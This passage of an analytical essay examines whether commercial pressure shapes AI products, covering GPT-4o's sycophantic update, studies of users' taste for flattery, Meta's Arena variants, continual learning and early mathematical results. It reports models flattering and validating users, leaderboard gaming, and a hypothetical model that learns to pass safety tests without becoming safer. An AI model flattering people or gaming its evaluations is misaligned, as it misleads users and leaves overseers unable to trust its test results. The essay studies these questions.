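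The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-release checks tested for it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a vague objection against good test results, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

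The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI gave the details about the thumbs signal and the testers' doubts in its second account, on 2 May.

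Neither account mentioned that the update had made people return more often. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported this in November. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one of these versions, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

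The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released HH. Staff later concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked.

OpenAI told the Times that it pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is reasonable, since people do return to useful products, but the return rate can't distinguish a more useful model from a more flattering one, and OpenAI had no other measure that could. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* points out that only the companies hold the records of how people use their models, so outsiders are even less able to tell the difference.

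The episode is good evidence for the commercial explanation because OpenAI could have released another finalist or kept the existing version. It chose the one that users liked and returned to, over objections from its own staff. The reports do not show that executives knowingly gave up candour for growth. The executives may simply have trusted their metrics more than their testers' impressions.

OpenAI's next step also points to a technical limit, since the company evidently could not immediately remove the sycophancy without losing abilities it wanted to keep. It went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had by then written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG had also improved mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those improvements by going back further.

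### Whether users want flattery

HH pleased the people who tested it but annoyed many of ChatGPT's most vocal users. Experiments suggest that flattery can produce either reaction, depending largely on how strong it is.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the best-known study of the subject, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 leading models questions in which people described something they had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also took the writer's side 51% of the time on Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

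Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect on users. In one of their three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. In half of the conditions, the model was flattering and endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. In the other half, it endorsed them less. People who talked to the flattering model became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated its quality 9% higher, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title.

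People also choose flattery when they can compare it with something else. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from random choice. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The other 45.4% chose one of the less flattering AIs, so companies could find a market for those too.

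However, more flattery than usual does not seem to help. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) recruited 1,510 American adults and had them make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before deciding, participants said which way they were leaning, and in most rounds they then talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes. With ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations the models raised supported the participant's leaning. Instructions to help participants feel confident in that leaning raised the share to 77%.

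Participants liked the more flattering version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they are the opposite of what you would expect if competition produced ever more flattering models. Participants more clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, which they were 5.6 percentage points less likely to choose again.

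These results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the usual amount of flattery to less, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people also preferred it to more, though only narrowly. The user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), from November, tested both less and more. Participants rated an "objective" version of an assistant 3.76 on average for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The ordinary version averaged 4.41 and 4.26, the highest of the four versions tested, two of which were deliberately sycophantic.

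Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level of flattery that users like best. That would support the commercial explanation, but training on human ratings could lead to the same level without anyone aiming for it. We also can't learn much from the experiments about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, because the conversations were short and the researchers paid the participants.

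People may also return to an agreeable model for reasons other than its agreeableness. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer, even though the advice was slanted. Talking to it also narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

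### Llama 4 and the voting site

User approval can benefit a company even before a model has any customers. Companies advertise high scores on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a site where visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by d points should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

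When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat" version of Llama 4 Maverick, as *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) recounts. That version ranked second on the site. The downloadable Maverick was a different model and ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted its ranking for such differences in style.

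The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

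Meta had also tested many other versions on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The site published scores only for models that their developers released, so a company could test many variants and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that the site was showing their model to voters less often than rival models.

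Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the models are equally good, because some will be lucky with their voters. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked in between. The margins of error were about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 if they are the usual 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average, since the largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages about two standard deviations above the mean. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of contests.

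The paper gives much larger estimates from a simulation, but they are inconsistent. It puts the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margin of error, and said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It promised to state this rule explicitly and to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes had arrived.

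Arena is right that new votes gradually remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a variant that really is better at pleasing voters. Arena considers it good that the site helps companies find their best models, but a model can please voters without being better at other things. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more data from the site raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters. Willison thought Arena's first response had missed the main problem, that the rules rewarded companies for gaming the ranking.

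The figure of 27 variants is a rare count of a company's unreleased models, but it is not evidence that Meta had a far more capable one. Developers usually finish with several versions of a model that differ in their post-training and are about equally good overall. Meta also did not release the experimental version that voters liked so much, which seems to have been more useful as an advertisement than as a product. If user approval alone determined what products are like, we would expect Meta to have released it.

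### Evidence against the commercial explanation

OpenAI has sometimes made its models less flattering, somewhat to its own disadvantage. GPT-5 is a better example of this than the withdrawal of HH, because keeping HH would have embarrassed the company. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

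OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". So it had accepted a less popular manner for a few months, then looked for ways to win people back. Concern for users and fear of liability probably both led OpenAI to adopt the safer, less validating model. The Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

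OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers after protests in August 2025, but retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune estimated this at about 100,000 people, but the number would be several times higher if ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, as the Times wrote. OpenAI gave up a product with devoted users, but there were so few of them that it may have lost little by doing so.

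Flattery also appears where the profit motive is weak or absent. A researcher warned of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for the problem in 2022, before it sold a chatbot. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues examined had openly available weights, so anyone can run them on their own computers. The developers of these seven gain much less from repeat use, yet the models still flattered people. Companies made most of them, so this doesn't rule out commercial influence, but it suggests that ordinary training on human preferences is enough to produce flattery.

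Business customers might push AI companies in the other direction. A firm that uses a model to review contracts or code loses money if the model approves bad work, so it has reason to pay for candour. If this pressure were strong, some of the models sold to developers might disagree with people as often as they agree. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 such models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products as of September 2026, and all of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But the researchers gave the models instructions that imitated a consumer chatbot, and a business can write its own instructions asking for criticism.

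The same comparison found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. Companies have released many more capable models in that time, and by 2026 ChatGPT had about twice as many weekly users as in April 2025. If growth depended on increasing flattery, newer models should have been more sycophantic than older ones.

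## Models that do not learn on the job

Because a chatbot's weights stay fixed after release, a programmer can correct the same mistake repeatedly and still see it in the next conversation. With continual learning, the corrections would last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site, that large firms had not rebuilt their work around AI because the models lacked basic abilities, above all continual learning, and not because management was stodgy. Patel thought these gaps made it hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models. If that is right, AI companies lose sales by leaving continual learning out, and a commercial explanation of what they release has to account for why they would do so.

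### How products imitate learning

A model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, reports that several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels. A model can pick up a firm's conventions from examples in the window, but it loses them when the conversation ends. Products therefore save notes in a separate database and put them back into the context later, which is how Claude can seem to remember a user. They also use retrieval, searching documents or the web and adding the relevant passages to the context. Every few months the developer trains a new version, partly on feedback from the old one, then tests and releases it.

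Only the retraining changes the model's weights. This matters for safety, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, because a company can delete a harmful document that its model retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Patel thinks that notes cannot replace learning for many skills. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, describes a queue of students who have never played the saxophone. Each student tries once and writes advice for the next, but no student will play well on the first attempt, however long the queue is. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doesn't think the gap matters much. On the blog Interconnects, Lambert argued that companies only need to keep scaling their present systems to get something indistinguishable from the way humans learn. If so, companies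 might not be pursuing continual learning because they don't need it.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the substitutes work. It uses sequences of related problems in six fields, including programming, disease forecasting and strategic games. In one sequence, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The model can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so its score should rise if it remembers what it has found. Halfway through, the tables get new names, which makes some of that knowledge useless.

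A strong model might score well without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system with no memory of earlier problems. They defined "gain" as the improvement from memory divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, a system that scores 40% without memory and 55% with it has improved by 15 points out of a possible 60, a gain of 25%.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with no special memory system, just the whole history in its context. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to maintain its own notepad. ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 per run. Models often repeated early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

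These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 75% a perfect learner could reach. But the results suggest that a company with a better method than notes and a long context could have sold a large improvement.

### Why new training damages old skills

The obvious improvement is to keep training the model on its own work, but a neural network stores many skills in the same weights, so a change that helps one skill can damage another. Researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting.

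A model with two weights shows how training on a new example can make a model forget an old one. Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to answer 2 to the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Its developer now wants it to answer 3 to the input (1, 0). Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on the answer when x₂ is zero. The model then answers 4 to the old input. Training on both examples together would find w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which give the right answer to each.

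Developers apply this remedy by mixing old material with the new. This makes learning slower and more expensive, because the developer has to process old text again whenever the model learns something. Somebody also has to choose the mixture, which is manageable for a release every few months but harder for a model that learns from thousands of workplaces every day.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) examined a milder case, in which developers continue a model's original training on newer text. Across models and training settings, the versions that learned more new knowledge also forgot more of the old. Some gained more than they lost, so this kind of update can be worthwhile, but no tested setting avoided the trade-off.

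Other methods have different weaknesses. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods and found that none handled every kind of change well. Methods based on distillation kept old knowledge but had trouble learning new facts. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but got worse when the reward signal was noisy. This is a serious drawback for a product because users' reactions are a noisy signal, as OpenAI found with its thumbs-up button.

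### Whose weights should change

Even if a company had a method that worked, it would have to decide whether all its customers should share what the model learns. If they share one set of weights, a law firm's confidential drafts could influence answers to a rival firm, and the model might repeat parts of those drafts. Malicious users could also try to teach the model bad behaviour, which would then reach every customer.

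A separate copy for each customer would avoid both problems but be very expensive to run. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one customer as for hundreds. Companies therefore process many customers' requests in batches. The Dwarkesh Podcast piece estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, runs efficiently only when it is writing more than 2,400 answers at once. A copy used by one person might need over 100 times as much computing per answer.

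Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper option. The developer freezes the shared weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If W is an 8,192 by 8,192 table of weights, the customer's version is W + BA, where B is 8,192 by, say, 16 and A is 16 by 8,192. W contains about 67 million numbers, while B and A together contain 262,144. The adapter's rank in this example is 16, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

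Take a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, and suppose the company adapts four such tables in each layer. The adapter then has about 84 million parameters. At two bytes each it takes up 0.17 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the whole model. If 200 customers are each waiting for their next token, the chips have to read the following amounts:

| | Extra storage per customer | Weights read to write one token for each of 200 customers |
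|---|---|---|
| One shared model | None | 140 GB |
| Shared model with 200 adapters | 0.17 GB | 174 GB |
| 200 separate copies | 140 GB | 28,000 GB |

By this measure, adapters add about 24% to the cost of writing, whereas separate copies multiply it by 200. Training an adapter is also affordable. It takes about four operations per model parameter per token instead of the usual six, because the developer doesn't compute changes to the frozen weights. For a customer who produces a million tokens of useful material a day, each day's training would take 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in under 12 minutes, at a cost of about 60 cents if it rents for $3 an hour. The long-context substitute, reading 500,000 tokens of saved notes on the same chip, would cost about 15 cents each time unless the company stored the intermediate results.

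These figures exclude the cost of engineers, of mixing in old material and of testing after each update. Still, they make it hard to argue that computing costs alone keep personal learning out of products. Transformer reports that Google already lets business customers tune its Gemini models with LoRA through its Vertex AI platform. But the customer has to prepare the training data and start the process, so the model isn't learning from its own experience.

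A bigger problem is that adapters are limited in what they can learn. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Adapters don't prevent forgetting either. The trade-off in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* also appeared with LoRA, at every rank the researchers tried. *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* found that rank strongly affected forgetting in image-recognition models when researchers merged one adapter after another into the original weights.

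### Safety tests that expire

When a company tests a model before release, it assumes that customers will use the same model. If the weights change every night, the test results gradually stop applying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this could happen to a coding assistant without anybody attacking it. Some users object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that it should usually comply when users object, so after thousands of conversations it refuses less often than it did in the tests. It may also become better at exploiting software flaws by working with security researchers.

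Continuous testing would help, but the model might learn from the tests how to pass them without becoming safer. The initiative suggests requiring a new test once a model has drifted past a set limit, or keeping the parts that learn separate from the parts that hold its safety training, though it considers neither idea fully developed. Adapters would make the problem worse in one respect, because a company with a million customers would have a million slightly different models to check.

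A cautious company therefore has reason to hold back even a method that works. But caution explains the absence of continual learning only if a working method exists.

### What researchers and companies have shown

The Continual Learning Bench results came from systems that use context and notes. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) introduced ImprintBench, which also covers methods that change the weights. ImprintBench tests whether a system has absorbed new information or can only repeat it. An automated process writes questions about news events, changes to open-source software and a user's evolving history, and the researchers can rerun it to get material that no model has seen.

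The questions test six abilities. A system has to acquire a new fact, replace an outdated one, understand an indirect reference and combine new facts with older knowledge. It also has to recognise when it doesn't know something and use a relevant fact without being reminded of it, as when a user who became a vegetarian last month asks for a restaurant. The researchers found systematic failures in both retrieval-based and training-based methods, so a company can't get robust learning just by allowing the weights to change and applying a familiar method.

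Academic researchers usually have less computing power than the companies and don't know their secret methods, so the companies' own work is more informative. Google has published some of its work. Its Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information is less likely to overwrite old skills.

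HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, while Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less." He added that people still had to prepare the data for it, and Google had not tested whether HOPE could pick up new skills in realistic settings.

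Google might have an unpublished, larger version of its Nested Learning model. But if it had considered Nested Learning the key to a decisive lead, it would have had good reason to keep the design secret.

Anthropic has sounded more confident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Some observers wondered whether Anthropic knew something that others did not. The statements suggest encouraging internal results, but predicting a solution suggests that the company did not already have a full one. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues from recent research that learning through weight changes may be closer than most people assume.

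### Whether a company would keep it

If a company had a model that could learn a job as a new employee does, it could charge prices closer to salaries than to software subscriptions. Office and professional workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. The company could also keep its customers more easily. Customers can switch suppliers easily now, but a customer whose model had spent months learning its business would have to train a replacement from scratch, so the supplier could raise its prices. Patel expects customers to foresee this and resist, but thinks many would accept it if the alternative was a model that never improved.

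The commercial explanation usually attributes a missing feature to profit, but here it predicts that a company with a model that learns on the job would sell it. The one remaining motive for secrecy is that competitors might work out the method by using the product. But the company would lose experience from real work every month it kept the model secret, and a rival that released a weaker learning model earlier might overtake it. Patel pointed out in August 2026 that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for four months before the public could, and that a delay like this would become a greater disadvantage once models learned from their users.

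A model that learns on the job might be worth having inside the company even if it were expensive or unreliable. Engineers could watch it closely, undo bad updates and prepare its training data, which a company couldn't do for millions of customers. Staff are less likely than strangers to sabotage it. They could also share one set of weights and keep it busy enough to run efficiently. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, among whom the heaviest users of coding agents went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. If the model learned company secrets, its developer would also have a reason not to release a copy.

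This explanation is plausible, but weaker for large customers. A bank with thousands of staff and agents could also make full use of its own copy of a model, and could afford a team of specialists to maintain it. A solution good enough for OpenAI's researchers should therefore be good enough to sell to some big firms, at least as an expensive service. If it needed so much attention that not even a bank would buy it, the developer would not have fully solved the problem.

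### What Patel's arguments add

Patel also inferred from the companies' spending that they expected their models to remain poor at learning on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. A company that expected its models to learn on the job soon would have little reason to pay for this. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might use.

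One objection is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but replied that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. A biologist had described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argued that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a new training process for every small task.

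The inference from spending is useful because it rests on what companies do with their money, but it only covers the near future. A company that expected its models to learn on the job within two years would still want to sell models with Excel skills this year. As one reader of the essay pointed out, practice environments could also teach models to learn better in context. The spending is therefore evidence that companies had no finished solution in late 2025, but weaker evidence that they had no promising experiment.

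Patel expected gradual progress, predicting that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, that competitors would soon copy it, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind about the timetable and expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Continual learning was still unsolved, but AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics that he now expected it to automate AI research, where many results are also easy to check. In the December essay, he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could work out human-like learning while lacking a child's ability to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that current models lack basic learning abilities, and remarked that GPT-6 could solve famous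 mathematical problems but couldn't do a video editor's job. But he no longer believed this weakness would prevent AI from speeding up the research needed to remove it.

The new forecast is therefore not evidence of a hidden solution. If anything, it suggests that old evidence will go out of date faster, because a company whose models do much of its research could get from a failed experiment to a working one within months.

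### The experiment that would settle it

For now, the evidence favours the explanation that companies don't sell models that learn on the job because they can't yet make them work well enough. Adapters are cheap enough to sell, and customers would pay a lot for a model that learned its job, but models updated with the published methods still lose earlier knowledge, fail to absorb new facts or fail to apply them. Commercial and practical considerations better explain why a company might keep a partial solution for its own staff.

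A company could test this by giving two identical copies of its best model the same work for three months. Both would have a long context, notes and retrieval, but only one would update its weights from its work. The company would then compare them on new tasks from the same workplace, old skills and the safety tests that the original model had passed. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a version of this test that would suit an AI company, in which agents work through a series of machine-learning research tasks and researchers measure how earlier tasks affect later ones.

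If the learning copy increasingly outperformed the non-learning copy, kept its old skills, passed the safety tests and cost little more to run, the company could sell it. Records showing that managers had shelved it to protect a lead or avoid disrupting an existing product would then be strong evidence for the commercial explanation. If it learned well but began to accept dangerous requests, and the company held it back for that reason, the precaution explanation would fit. If it improved only while engineers repaired it every week, a capability limit could still explain why it wasn't released, even if the company found it useful enough to keep running.

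## Results that appeared before the models: from Q* to the Riemann hypothesis

Only an AI company could run such an experiment on its best model, and outsiders would learn the outcome only from an announcement or a leak. Several times since 2023, outsiders have heard of a result weeks or months before they could use the model behind it. These cases, most of them in mathematics, give rough measurements of the release gap.

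### GPT-4, Q* and o1

According to its system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, after testing it for dangers and training it further to behave better. Bill Gates wrote that OpenAI had shown him the model in September 2022, answering 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from a school biology exam. He didn't publish this until a week after the release. Microsoft put an early version into its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and didn't say so until March, so some people used GPT-4 for five weeks without knowing it.

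The next case began with a leak. On 22 November 2023, as Altman was returning to OpenAI after his dismissal, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they believed could threaten humanity. Some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Reuters' source said that the model could solve grade-school mathematics problems when given a lot of computing power.

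OpenAI confirmed very little of this. In an interview with The Verge a week later, Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak" but wouldn't describe the project. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. Other claims were only rumour. People guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning and A*, two well-known algorithms, and an anonymous document claimed that OpenAI had an AI that could break a standard form of encryption.

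OpenAI had already reported a score of 92% for GPT-4 on a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, so if Q* excited researchers, it was probably because of how it learned or how much it improved with extra computation. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and was aimed at reasoning. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview, which the press identified as Strawberry. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Q*, so the link between the two depends on anonymous sources. If they were right, a model based on Q* reached the public almost ten months after the first report of the project.

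OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. But customers did not get the full o1 until 5 December, and the preview they got in September solved about 45%. OpenAI sold the model's reasoning ability but hid its raw reasoning from customers, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for doing so.

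The Q* reports were therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI had. The most dramatic version implied far more than o1, but anyone who dismissed the whole story would have missed an important change in how companies train models.

### The Olympiad model of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils with six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 Google's specialised systems reached silver-medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

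On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded the proofs. Wei described it as a general-purpose reasoning model and credited its performance to new reinforcement learning methods and more computation when the model is run. He wrote that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, released in early August, did not have it. Delaney and Acharya cite the case as part of a growing pattern of companies keeping systems that are considerably more advanced than those the public can use.

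The model's lead over public models depended on how people used the public ones. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 13 points on the same problems, too few for a bronze medal. But within days of OpenAI's announcement, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang of the University of California, Los Angeles, got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems by having it repeatedly check and correct its own proofs. They built this procedure after the problems were public, and at first they gave Gemini a general hint on two of them. Even so, much of the apparent gap came from how much work went into each problem and how that work was organized.

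Google reached the same score as OpenAI, and the Olympiad's own graders confirmed it on 21 July. On 1 August Google began selling a version of that system, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, to subscribers who paid $250 a month. This version was faster than the one that had won gold, which took hours on a hard problem, but Google rated it at bronze level. Google gave the gold-level version to a small group of mathematicians. It sold the weaker version because it was more convenient, as OpenAI had done a few months earlier with o3. This fits the commercial explanation, although Google also didn't yet know how to make the better system fast.

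The public got access to comparable ability on 27 November 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised model that also solved five of the six problems. By February 2026, Google offered subscribers a version of Deep Think with a gold-level score. It is less clear which OpenAI product first matched the experimental model. Two companies had reached the same score in the same week and a third caught up within about four months, so OpenAI did not have a long lead in mathematics to protect.

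### OpenAI's results in autumn 2026

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that what he calls the craziest six months in the history of mathematics began on 20 May 2026. That day, OpenAI announced that an AI had resolved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the AI was an internal model.

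OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level math problems. At that score, the benchmark can no longer show whether an unreleased model is better, but solving an open problem still can. Five days after the release, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

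The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof either that smooth flows always stay smooth or that they can break down. OpenAI's proof shows a breakdown in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model that produced the proof had been in training only since late August. OpenAI started the model on the problem on 1 September and had the proof on the 5th. The model was still in training when GPT-6 Astra went on sale, so it was not an old model that OpenAI had kept hidden.

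The company also spent much more on the problem than most customers could. It began with about 100 copies of the model working as agents and increased the number to as many as 10,000. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens they wrote across all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices, including $6.5 million for the 130 billion written for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's executives said the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

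We can't tell from this result how much was due to the model and how much to the spending. *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, describes a chart OpenAI published in which the internal model solved up to about 48% of a selection of open problems, nearly three times GPT-6 Astra's best result. That is a large difference for two models so close in age, although OpenAI chose the problems.

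The results OpenAI released on 6 October, 706 by Williams's count, are better evidence that the model itself was stronger. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computation equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which is available to subscribers. If that average leaves out failed attempts, and about half of all attempts failed after similar effort, the full average would be about six hours per result, which customers could still obtain. Neither expert guidance nor enormous spending can explain most of these results, so the model's training probably does.

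People outside OpenAI had also made progress on fluid equations, using commercially available models. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about them. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

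### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

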